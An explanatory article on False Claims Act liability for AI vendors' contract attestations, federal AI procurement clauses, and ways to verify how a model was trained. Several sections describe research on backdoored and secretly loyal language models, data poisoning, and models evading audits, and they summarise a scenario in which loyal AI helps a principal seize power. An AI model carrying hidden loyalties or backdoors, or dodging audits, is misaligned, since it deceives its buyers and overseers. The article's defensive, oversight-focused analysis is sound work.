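# Contractual attestations and False Claims Act liability for AI supply-chain claims

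## What is a contract attestation, and when does a false one become fraud?

An attestation is a signed statement of fact or compliance that a vendor gives to a government buyer. US federal contracts mostly call it a "representation", "certification" or "affirmation". It usually covers something the buyer cannot easily check, such as whether a company is a small business, whether its steel is American, or whether anyone has tampered with an AI model. A vendor that obtains federal money through a statement it knows to be false may be liable under the False Claims Act (FCA), a civil statute that Congress passed in 1863 in response to fraud by Civil War defence contractors. A liable vendor owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty linked to inflation, according to the Department of Justice's *The False Claims Act* (2025). Recoveries under the Act reached nearly $7 billion in fiscal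 year 2025, an all-time high according to WilmerHale's *False Claims Act Year in Review* (2026).

### How a vendor's statement enters a contract

Most vendor attestations are standard statements. A company that wants federal business fills them in when it registers in an online database, the System for Award Management. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, requires the company to review them at least once a year. The company does not have to sign them again when it bids for a contract. Under the regulation's *Annual Representations and Certifications* (2026), it verifies by submitting an offer that the posted statements are "current, accurate, complete" on that date, and they become part of the offer. If the company wins, they become part of the contract.

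The standard list covers matters such as domestic manufacture, banned telecommunications equipment, business with Iran and unpaid taxes. It contains nothing about how a vendor trained an AI model, so a promise about training has to appear in a special clause, the vendor's own proposal, or its answers to an agency's questionnaire.

A vendor continues to make statements to the government after winning a contract. When it submits an invoice, it requests payment and also describes the goods it delivered. Some contracts also require periodic affirmations. Under the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), for example, a senior company official signs a statement every year that the firm still meets the security rules. *The Expanding False Claims Act* (K&L Gates, 2026) advises contractors to expect the same scrutiny of proposals, questionnaires and compliance reports that investigators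 once reserved for invoices.

### Breach and fraud

Most breaches of contract are not fraud. If a vendor delivers late or its product misses a specification, it has breached its contract, and the government can withhold payment, demand a repair, end the contract or sue for its loss. Fraud under the FCA requires a falsehood, a culpable state of mind, and a material connection to federal money. In *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court wrote that the Act is not a vehicle for punishing "garden-variety" breaches.

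An attestation's verb tense can affect whether it supports an FCA claim. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes *United States ex rel. Lynn v. City of Detroit*, which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in April 2026. Detroit had signed a document saying it "agrees to comply" with federal transit rules. Performance reports on its transport service for disabled passengers used a 40-minute pickup window, but the rule required 30. The court held that the city had made a promise about the future, which cannot support an FCA claim. Later forms used the present tense, but the city didn't start signing them until 2019, after the alleged violations.

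A broken promise may still count as fraud under a theory lawyers call promissory fraud, because someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it is lying about their present intentions. The Sixth Circuit has never endorsed that theory in FCA cases. In an AI contract, the safer course for the government is to ask for statements of present fact instead of promises such as "We will keep our training systems secure." For example, "This model contains no undisclosed modification" is either true or false on the day someone signs it.

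### The elements of a false claim

The U.S. Code lists seven kinds of False Claims Act violation. In procurement, the most important are presenting a false claim for payment and making a false statement material to such a claim. Conspiring to do either is also a violation. According to a primer from the law firm Dykema, a plaintiff must prove a claim, its falsity, the required state of mind, and materiality. Some cases also require proof of causation. Most of the examples that follow are settlements from Gibson Dunn's survey, so their facts are government allegations that no court has established.

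A *claim* is any request for federal money, whether made to a federal official or to a contractor or grantee spending federal funds. In January 2026 a contractor agreed to pay about $3.5 million over its invoices to the Department of Energy. It had too little work for its employees but told them to record full shifts. Each request for payment for those hours was a claim.

*Falsity* means that something in the claim, or in a statement behind it, is untrue or misleading. In February 2026, two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over government allegations that for more than a decade they skipped required tests of their mixes and sent Ohio's transport department results copied from earlier submissions. Courts disagree over whether a statement must be *objectively* false, which would rule out disputes about interpretation. Most courts that have considered the question still require it,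 according to a survey of recent decisions on the legal site Mondaq, while the Seventh Circuit has rejected the requirement. The disagreement would matter for a loosely worded attestation, because two honest engineers could differ about whether a training dataset is "documented".

*Scienter*, the required state of mind, means that the vendor knew the statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The government does not have to prove a specific intent to defraud, and since the Supreme Court's 2023 *SuperValu* decision, scienter has depended on what the defendant actually believed. A maker of shipping containers agreed to pay $2.6 million for using cheap foreign-flagged vessels on roughly 35 military contracts that required American ones. A firm that had misread the clause might have had a defence, but the government alleged that this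 one gave military authorities misleading information when they asked about it, which would be hard to explain as an honest mistake.

A falsehood is *material* if it has a natural tendency to influence the government's decision to pay, or could influence it. A common example is a contract term requiring American-made staplers, a hypothetical from the oral argument in *Escobar* that SCOTUSblog recounts. A contractor that does the work well but uses a foreign stapler has broken a term of the contract, but hardly any agency would refuse to pay because of it.

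*Causation* links the defendant's act to the false claim or to the loss. Treble damages cover only what the government lost "because of" the violation, and the Act also reaches anyone who *causes* another party to present a false claim. In June 2026 two contractors paid to settle a case about contracts set aside for businesses owned by disabled veterans. One had falsely certified that it qualified. The government alleged that the other had caused the resulting breaches through its part in the misrepresentation. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) points out that a developer that sells its model to a defence contractor could be in a similar position, even if it never deals with the Pentagon itself. The strictest causation rules come from kickback cases, where three appeals courts now require proof that the claim would not have arisen without the illegal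 payment.

### Express certification, implied certification and fraudulent inducement

A statement can make a claim false in more than one way. One is a false *express certification*, in which the vendor explicitly states that it complies when it does not. For example, the business that wrongly certified itself as veteran-owned won seven contracts that way between May 2017 and June 2018.

Under *implied certification*, a vendor's request for payment can be false without containing a statement that is false on its face. Its description of the goods or services misleads because it omits the vendor's breach of an important requirement. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in *Escobar*. According to the summary in SCOTUSblog's *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar*, the theory can apply when the claim makes specific representations about what the vendor provided and the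 omission turns them into half-truths. The contract does not have to label the requirement a condition of payment. An invoice for "one AI model, as specified" might therefore be false even with no certificate attached, though the parties would probably dispute whether those five words are specific enough.

Under the theory of *fraudulent inducement*, if a vendor lied to win a contract, courts can treat later claims under it as false, including claims for work the vendor did properly. The Supreme Court reached that result in 1943 in *United States ex rel. Marcus v. Hess*, which involved electrical contractors who had rigged bids for public works. The theory suits AI models fairly well because a compromised model may still do nearly everything its buyer asks. But if someone alters the model only after the contract begins, the statement that won the contract was true, and the case must rest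 on later certifications and invoices.

### What a violation costs, and who can sue

The U.S. Code sets damages at three times the government's loss. A court may reduce the multiple to two if the violator cooperates fully and tells investigators everything it knows within 30 days of learning of the violation, before any prosecution or lawsuit has begun and before it knows of an investigation.

Defendants also face a penalty for each violation, in addition to damages. Phillips & Cohen's *False Claims Act Penalties Annual Increase for Inflation* gives the current range as $14,308 to $28,619 for penalties assessed after July 3, 2025. The figures would normally have risen in 2026, but a government shutdown kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the price data. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies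 to keep the old figures. Penalties add up when a scheme involves many small claims. In March 2026, a court ordered a salesman in a pharmacy kickback case to pay about $16.3 million in trebled damages and $14.7 million in penalties. A court can impose penalties even when the government has lost nothing.

Either the Justice Department or a private person can bring the case. A private person who does so, called a *relator*, sues in the government's name and keeps part of the proceeds. This is known as a *qui tam* suit. The relator files the complaint in secret and gives the evidence to the government, which has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to take over. If it declines, the relator can continue alone and receive up to 30 percent of the recovery. The cap is lower when the government joins (Doyle, 2021, *Qui Tam*). Relators are often employees, who know things that auditors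 don't. Relators filed nearly 1,300 such suits in fiscal year 2025.

Doyle wrote in 2021 that constitutional challenges to the qui tam provisions had generally failed. In 2024, however, a federal district court in Florida held that the provisions violate the Constitution. The Justice Department was still appealing that ruling in February 2026, when WilmerHale described robust enforcement of the Act as "at risk".

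### Backdoors, secret loyalties and principals

All of this law developed around asphalt, ships and medical bills, but the defect of concern here is less visible. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses "integrity" to mean that an AI system is free of secret or unauthorised changes to its behaviour, and describes several ways a system can lose it.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that writes exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software project, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

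A *secret loyalty* is a disposition to advance a particular actor's interests, trained into a model without the knowledge of its operators, auditors and users. According to Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, that actor, the *principal*, could be a foreign state, an executive at the company that built the model, or another powerful actor. A summary of the work, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, sorts loyalties by how broad a range of situations triggers the behaviour and how far the model chooses its own means. At the narrow end, where a password triggers one fixed action, a secret loyalty is a backdoor that serves a particular actor. At the broad end, the model checks every situation for a chance to help its principal and decides for itself how to do so.

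Researchers have already built the narrow kind. The same summary reports a 2026 experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen-2.5 models to favour a principal under specific conditions. With a realistic level of access, auditors who could only query the models failed to tell them from ordinary ones. Asking a model outright never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. Kwon and colleagues still considered it an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods.

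A government buyer has reason to care because of where the models are used. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the research agenda describes models serving military personnel on classified networks and supporting the selection of targets. A compromised model could insert vulnerabilities into government software or lead intelligence analysts to underestimate an adversary. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises one of the worst scenarios, from Davidson (2026), in which secretly loyal systems take over AI research, pass the loyalty on to their successors and finally help their principal seize power.

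AI models are also hard to inspect. An agency that doubts its asphalt can drill a core out of the road and test it. The equivalent test for a model is unreliable, so the agency relies on what the people who trained it say. Lawyers who write about AI and the FCA have mostly focused on a different problem. In *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, Henry Fina and Matthew Suzor expect most cases to concern exaggerated capabilities, and they warn that a vendor could argue that a flaw developed in the model without human direction. That argument is weaker when someone installed a loyalty on purpose. But a secretly loyal model may perform exactly as advertised, in which case the only false statements would be about its origins.

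### One contract in three versions

A hypothetical contract can show how the law applies. A vendor sells an AI model to a federal agency for three years and sends 36 monthly invoices of $1 million each. Once a year, the vendor signs a statement that authorised staff trained the model on documented data and that the model contains no undisclosed modification, but the model has had a secret loyalty since it was delivered.

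In version A, one engineer installed the loyalty alone, and everyone else at the company, including the official who signed the statement, believed the statement was true. In version B, a few senior people knew about the loyalty, including the signer. In version C, the model is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive.

In every version, the invoices are claims and the annual statement is untrue, at least in its last part. Version B is closest to the cases courts already know, because a person signed what they knew to be a lie. In version A, the one person with full knowledge signed nothing, and it is far from obvious that the company "knew" anything. In version C, if the chief executive ordered the training, authorised staff may well have carried it out on documented data. Two of the three assurances could then be literally true, and the government's case would rest on the words "no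 undisclosed modification".

The amount a vendor would owe depends on the number of invoices and on how much the court decides the agency lost. Weil's *Understanding the False Claims Act* notes that each invoice counts as a separate false claim in cases about federal reimbursement. If the same rule applied here, 36 invoices would bring penalties of between $515,088 and $1,030,284. If a court also treated the whole $36 million price as lost, trebling would add $108 million. If it decided that the agency had received a working model and lost nothing, the vendor would owe only the penalties and the costs of the lawsuit, roughly one month's revenue from the contract.

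## What must AI vendors now promise in federal contracts?

The main terms on which civilian agencies buy AI come from a General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause and an OMB memorandum. Neither requires a vendor to sign a statement like the one in that hypothetical contract, that its model contains no undisclosed modification, or to declare that the model has no hidden loyalty. Both require other statements, and a few of those could be false if the model is secretly loyal.

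### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the contracts through which much of the government buys commercial technology. Its clause 552.239-7001, on safeguarding government data in large language models (LLMs), took effect on October 19, 2026, after two drafts and two rounds of public comment. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from an agency's published regulation that its contracting staff must follow without waiting for formal rulemaking. A deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). Contracting officers may also add such changes to existing contracts if the vendor gets something of value in return.

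The clause applies when the government buys an LLM, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data passes through it. It covers chatbots, agents and AI-enabled document tools, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, including click-through agreements. A vendor therefore can't use its terms of service to undo its contractual promises.

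The clause mostly imposes duties and requires few signed statements. One reason may be that GSA's own regulation, reproduced in Koses's memorandum, bars it from requiring a certification unless 41 U.S.C. 1304 allows it. That statute allows certifications that Congress has specifically imposed or that the head of the agency has approved after a written justification. GSA's March 2026 draft called for "written certification" that a vendor had deleted government data at the end of the contract, while the final clause calls for written documentation of the deletion. The change in label makes little difference under the FCA, because a false deletion record is a false statement whatever its title. However, adding a formal certification about hidden loyalties would require the support of Congress or GSA's head.

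A vendor can incur liability under a clause like this by submitting a false document that the clause requires. If it instead breaches a duty and sends an invoice without disclosing the breach, the government would have to rely on implied certification. A bare agreement to follow the clause would probably not be enough in the Sixth Circuit, given its decision about Detroit's buses.

### Vetting, attestations and the 72-hour notice

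Many companies that sell AI to the government did not train the model they sell. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and gets its model through a click-through agreement it cannot negotiate. As the prime contractor, the company deals directly with the government, but it knows little about how the developer trained the model.

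The clause makes the prime contractor responsible but requires only "best efforts" in choosing and overseeing subcontractors. The contractor must copy the clause into certain subcontracts (called flowdown). It demonstrates compliance through those flowdowns, attestations from its subcontractors, and records of its own checks.

These subcontractor attestations are the part of the clause most likely to produce a signed false statement. Suppose a developer attests that it follows the clause while its staff keep government prompts they were supposed to delete, and the prime contractor bills the agency in good faith. The developer may have *caused* a false claim even though it sent the government no invoice. Liability for a secret loyalty is harder to establish this way, because a loyalty that breaches no duty in the clause does not make the attestation false.

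The clause may also fail to cover the company that trained the model. In Wiley's summary, a "subcontractor" is a firm that supplies goods or services for the contract and also processes, transmits or handles government data. If a prime contractor downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer may never see a government prompt and would seem to fall outside the definition. The chipmaker Nvidia had argued for roughly this result. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a comment by Nvidia's external affairs chief that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule is reasonable for protecting data but works badly against hidden loyalties, because the people who train a model are the ones best placed to install a loyalty, whether or not they handle the buyer's data.

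A contractor must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The June draft had required notice of any known failure to comply, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). If a company found that someone had tampered with its model in a way that violated the clause, and did not report it, the missed notice would help the government show that the company knew its later invoices were misleading.

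### What the model does and how it changes

The only duty in the clause that directly concerns training requires the contractor to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when answering factual questions. Under the same sentence, the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete. Read literally, "reasonable efforts" does not qualify this requirement, which would make it absolute, though GSA probably did not intend that.

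How far this duty covers a secret loyalty depends on who installed it and what it does. If, in version C of the hypothetical contract, the chief executive had the model trained to slant its analysis in the executive's favour, the company would struggle to claim it had made a reasonable effort at objectivity. In version A, the company has arguably kept its promise, because it may have made every reasonable effort while one engineer undermined them. If the loyalty never affects factual answers, for instance because the model only plants weaknesses in software, the duty may not apply at all.

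The contractor must also tell the government about a material change to the model that degrades performance or truthfulness, materially increases bias, or weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. It is due within seven calendar days after the contractor identifies the change. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that this gives the government no advance warning.

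In the hypothetical contract, the loyalty was present at delivery, so nothing changed and no notice was ever due. If an engineer added the loyalty in a later update, the seven-day notice period would start only when the contractor identified the change, which the engineer would have a strong reason to hide. Lawyers could then argue over whether the engineer's knowledge counts as the contractor's.

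When a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the new version is major and 15 if it is minor. The agency may also run its own automated tests, at any stage, on the system its staff actually use, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. The tests can cover bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

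A right to test is not a promise by the vendor, but it could still lead to a false statement, for example if the vendor gave testers a clean copy of the model and said it was the one in service. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that testing is a weak safeguard on its own.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the contractor must supply a summary of any intermediate actions that the system records. GSA added a caution that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That wording would make it difficult to sue a vendor merely because an accurate log didn't show why a model acted as it did, but it would not protect a vendor that doctored the log.

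### How the drafts changed

The March draft was much broader. It covered AI that contractors used internally as well as AI they sold. It made contractors responsible for the compliance of any company that "directly or indirectly" provided, operated or licensed the system. According to Baker Botts, contractors would also have had 30 days after award to disclose every AI system they used, including how its developer had trained it. They could have used only "American AI Systems", but GSA eased that rule in June in favour of risk-based screening for foreign ownership.

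The June draft covered only LLMs that process government data. It added a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). But its duties still applied to the whole supply chain, including developers and service providers who might have no part in the government contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned their clients in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. In the final version, GSA limited flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data.

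Industry's main complaint was that contractors lack control over the AI models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), argued that most contractors neither own nor run the models they supply. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Baker Botts argued that the March draft would have contractors certify things they had no practical way to verify, and that the FCA would apply once they filed the certification.

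That complaint is a fair reason to ask less of resellers, but a weaker reason to ask less of developers, who know how they trained their models. GSA could have moved the hardest promises to developers, but the final clause mostly reduces resellers' duties and leaves out some developers altogether.

Some changes were less favourable to vendors. The final clause replaced "due diligence" in the June draft with "best efforts". "Best efforts" looks like a more demanding standard, although it now applies to fewer companies. The final clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft let it suspend one until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed performance problems.

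The most disputed change concerned "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI". The March draft said that contractors "must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs. GSA replaced that ban with the duty of reasonable efforts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026) and called the old requirement unworkable both technically and contractually.

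Civil-liberties groups were relieved but wary. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an administration with a political agenda could still read the new wording broadly and use it to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means.

Their concern about political pressure is a strong reason to drop the ban. But no other reported term in any of the drafts came so close to a promise against hidden loyalties. A developer that secretly trained a model to favour a political party would have violated the ban, however much effort it had put into accuracy elsewhere. The ban might not have covered a model's loyalty to a chief executive with no ideological programme. A narrower ban, on training a model to serve any person's interests without telling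 the buyer, would avoid most of the argument over ideology.

### OMB's memorandum M-26-04

The executive order still binds agencies, regardless of GSA's clause. OMB told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, dated December 11, 2025. When an agency buys an LLM, it must require enough information from the vendor to judge whether the product follows the two unbiased AI principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality (Fox Rothschild, *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*, 2025). The final GSA clause still requires contractors to provide documentation and testing methods tied to those principles on request. In May 2026, the Energy Department issued its own instructions to contracting officers in *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026).

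For FCA purposes, these documents may matter more than any promise about effort, because a description of how a developer trained and tested a model is a statement about the past and present that can be false. If a vendor left a known loyalty out of a document that claimed to describe the model's training in full, the government could argue that the vendor had told a half-truth to win the contract.

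OMB also declared compliance with the unbiased AI principles "material to contract eligibility and payment". Baker Botts reads that phrase as deliberate groundwork for FCA cases, although such a label does not settle materiality in court. GSA has since cut the principles back to a duty to make reasonable efforts and a duty to supply documents, so the government's clearest language on materiality now applies to a promise that is hard to break.

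### The secure-software form

Federal agencies once collected a signed, government-wide statement about how vendors built their software. After the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian intelligence hid malicious code in a widely used network-management product, President Biden ordered tighter software security in May 2021. In 2022, OMB's memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to use only software whose producers attested to secure development practices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a common form for these attestations in March 2024.

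The company's chief executive or a designated employee signed the form. It covered secure build environments, a good-faith effort to maintain trusted source-code supply chains, records of where code came from, and checks for vulnerabilities. It addressed source code, not training data or a model's behaviour. Even so, it showed that the government could get a senior person to attest to how a product was made.

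President Biden tried to strengthen the scheme in January 2025 by ordering officials to check attestations and allowing them to refer failures to the Attorney General. President Trump removed those provisions that June. In January 2026, OMB memorandum M-26-05 rescinded the government-wide requirement, which OMB described as burdensome and unproven. Each agency now decides whether to collect the form, and a vendor that submits a false one would still be making a false statement.

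### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

Breaking these commitments would not by itself violate the FCA, because signing the accord is not a claim for payment. That would change if an agency wrote a commitment into a contract and the vendor billed for the work while hiding a breach. Even without such a contract term, the government could sue for fraudulent inducement if a vendor's proposal falsely stated that an outside auditor had reviewed its models under the accord, and the statement helped it win the contract.

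### The promises by subject and strength

The table sorts the current promises, all from the GSA clause, by how easily they can turn out to be untrue. An absolute promise is broken whenever the facts don't match it. A knowledge-based promise depends on what the vendor has found out, and an efforts-based promise depends on how hard the vendor tried. The government must prove scienter in every case. The 72-hour notice is listed as knowledge-based because a vendor can report only the violations it knows about.

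| Subject | Absolute | Knowledge-based | Efforts-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Delete government data at the end of the contract and document the deletion | Report a material violation within 72 hours | Vet subcontractors that handle government data (best efforts) |
| Origin | None | None specific to origin | Screen for foreign ownership or control according to risk |
| Behaviour | Supply documentation and testing methods on request; arguably, acknowledge uncertainty | None specific to behaviour | Train and configure the model for accurate, objective answers (reasonable efforts) |
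| Change notice | Pass on an outside provider's notice that it is discontinuing a model, within five business days | Report a harmful material change within seven days of identifying it | Give access to a replacement model before the switch (reasonable efforts) |
| Training integrity | None | None, unless tampering also triggers one of the notices above | None, beyond the duty to train for accuracy |

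## What can a vendor truthfully certify about how its model was trained?

No current contract term requires a vendor to certify that nobody tampered with its training, and an honest vendor would have trouble signing such a broad promise. A developer can know who had access to its training systems, which datasets it recorded and which tests it ran, but with current methods it usually can't tell whether the finished model has a hidden behaviour.

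### What a developer knows about its own training

Access is the easiest part to document. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers require several people to approve any dataset change or model release, and that they keep logs nobody can alter. A developer that does this can say who could change the model and who approved it. It can also compute a hash of the finished weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it to check that the agency is being served the model the developer approved.

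Checking a model's weights against a fixed fingerprint doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot at each step, but they expect storage to become a major bottleneck. It is therefore much easier for a developer to show that nobody swapped the model after training than to show that nobody interfered earlier.

A developer can also list its datasets, but it knows far less about who wrote their contents. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. DeepSeek's staff could still have sworn truthfully that none of them had tampered with R1.

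A very small amount of malicious text may be enough to plant a backdoor in a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports on 72 models of four sizes, trained from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents in their training data. The backdoor was harmless and made a model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough to plant it, but 250 were at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

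Producing gibberish on cue is much simpler than serving a principal, so the experiment doesn't show how much data it would take to instill a loyalty. In a related test, further training on clean text also slowly weakened a backdoor. The experiment matters more for what a developer can say about its data, because a developer can truthfully say it filtered its data even if the model is poisoned. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned documents. For 250 to slip through, the data would have to contain 250,000, which would still be only 0.00029 percent of the training text they assume for a very large model.

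Developers know which tests they ran and what the results were, and some already publish accounts of them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company monitored training data and tested part of that monitoring by attacking it. A developer can easily and honestly sign a statement such as "we ran these tests and found nothing", but its value to a buyer depends on how often the tests detect a problem when one exists.

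### How often audits find a hidden behaviour

In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only query the model did not. This result is encouraging for developers auditing their own models, but it comes from only one model and four teams.

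Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would rarely admit to. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised that to 58 percent. On the type of model hardest to audit, the agent averaged 22.2 percent across tools.

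In *AuditBench*, the tools that looked inside the models did worse than the best tools that only queried them, which complicates the lesson of the 2025 experiment. The human teams in that experiment may have benefited more from the training data, which the agent didn't have, than from the weights.

A serious audit today would probably achieve higher percentages, since the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow extra training may be easier to find than ones spread more diffusely through a model.

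Suppose one model in 100 has a planted loyalty and the audit never raises a false alarm. If an audit that detects 58 percent of loyalties finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls from 1 percent to about 0.42 percent. If an audit that detects only 22.2 percent finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.78 percent.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that reviewing the training data could identify the planted examples where queries had failed to expose a secret loyalty.

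### Scanning for triggers

Researchers have had more success with ordinary backdoors, where they can search for a specific trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner that needs only a model's files. The team, from Microsoft, noticed that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of what it has memorised, then tests whether any fragment makes the model behave abnormally, for instance by making its output suddenly very predictable.

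The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed phrase and five of six with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft describes the scanner as one component of a broader defence and notes that it cannot examine a model that customers reach only through an online interface. The developer of such a model could run the scanner, but an agency buying access could not.

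The scanner also relies on signs of memorisation, which not every backdoored model shows. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested it on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs. They instead train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two diverge. This method requires no guess about the trigger or the behaviour, and it worked on backdoors, deliberate underperformance and political censorship. But the trusted model must be clean, and a developer that used its own earlier model might be comparing one compromised model with another.

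In November 2026, Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* read part of the trigger directly from the weights, without running the model. The method succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In eight models trained to evade it, traces of the trigger remained, but the method no longer ranked them at the top of its list. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that depend on meaning, such as a fact about the date, instead of a fixed string of characters. Even though they knew the hidden action, their methods worked only on toy examples.

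A broad secret loyalty would be harder again, because it may have no single trigger to find.

### The 2022 proofs

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) are undetectable. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could keep a secret way to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

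One result applies to any classifier but assumes that the auditor can only query it. If digital signatures are secure, no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. In the other result, the auditor can see everything, including the weights and the training data, and still can't tell the two models apart. However, that proof covers only two simple training methods and assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

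The proofs are a reason to doubt that anyone will build a test that finds every possible backdoor. Neither shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, and the Microsoft scanner detects some. The full-access result also exposes a gap in record-keeping. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers that training requires, so an inspector who checked the data and code would find nothing wrong.

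### Records that match a model

If tests can't settle the question, a buyer might ask for evidence of how the developer made the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer can record for each training run: the versions of the data and code, the settings, the random seeds, the hardware, the start and end times, and a fingerprint of the resulting model. The developer signs this record and ties it to the exact model file, so an agency can confirm that the record belongs to the model it received.

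A digital signature shows who vouched for a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that produces a signed list of a model's ingredients, deals with this by letting users run only pre-approved training procedures, because anyone who could run arbitrary code during training could falsify the list. So far the approved procedures cover only simple classification and regression tasks, which are far less complex than training a large language model.

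Researchers want to replace trust in the record-keeper with proof. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea of a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a checker that particular data produced a particular model. One of the paper's methods commits the developer to its random seed in advance, which partly closes the gap in the 2022 proofs. Another relies on the fact that models temporarily fit recent training data too closely, which helps a checker tell whether a given item was included.

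A buyer worried about hidden loyalties mostly wants proof that certain data was *not* included, which is harder to provide than proof that it was. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a way to provide it. The paper notes that earlier statistical methods could usually show only that a developer had used some data, while formal proofs of training required a lot of computation and in several cases worked only for tiny models. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that cryptographic checks depend on exact matches, so they treat a slightly reworded copy of a banned document as different data.

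### Opinions, half-truths and knowledge qualifiers

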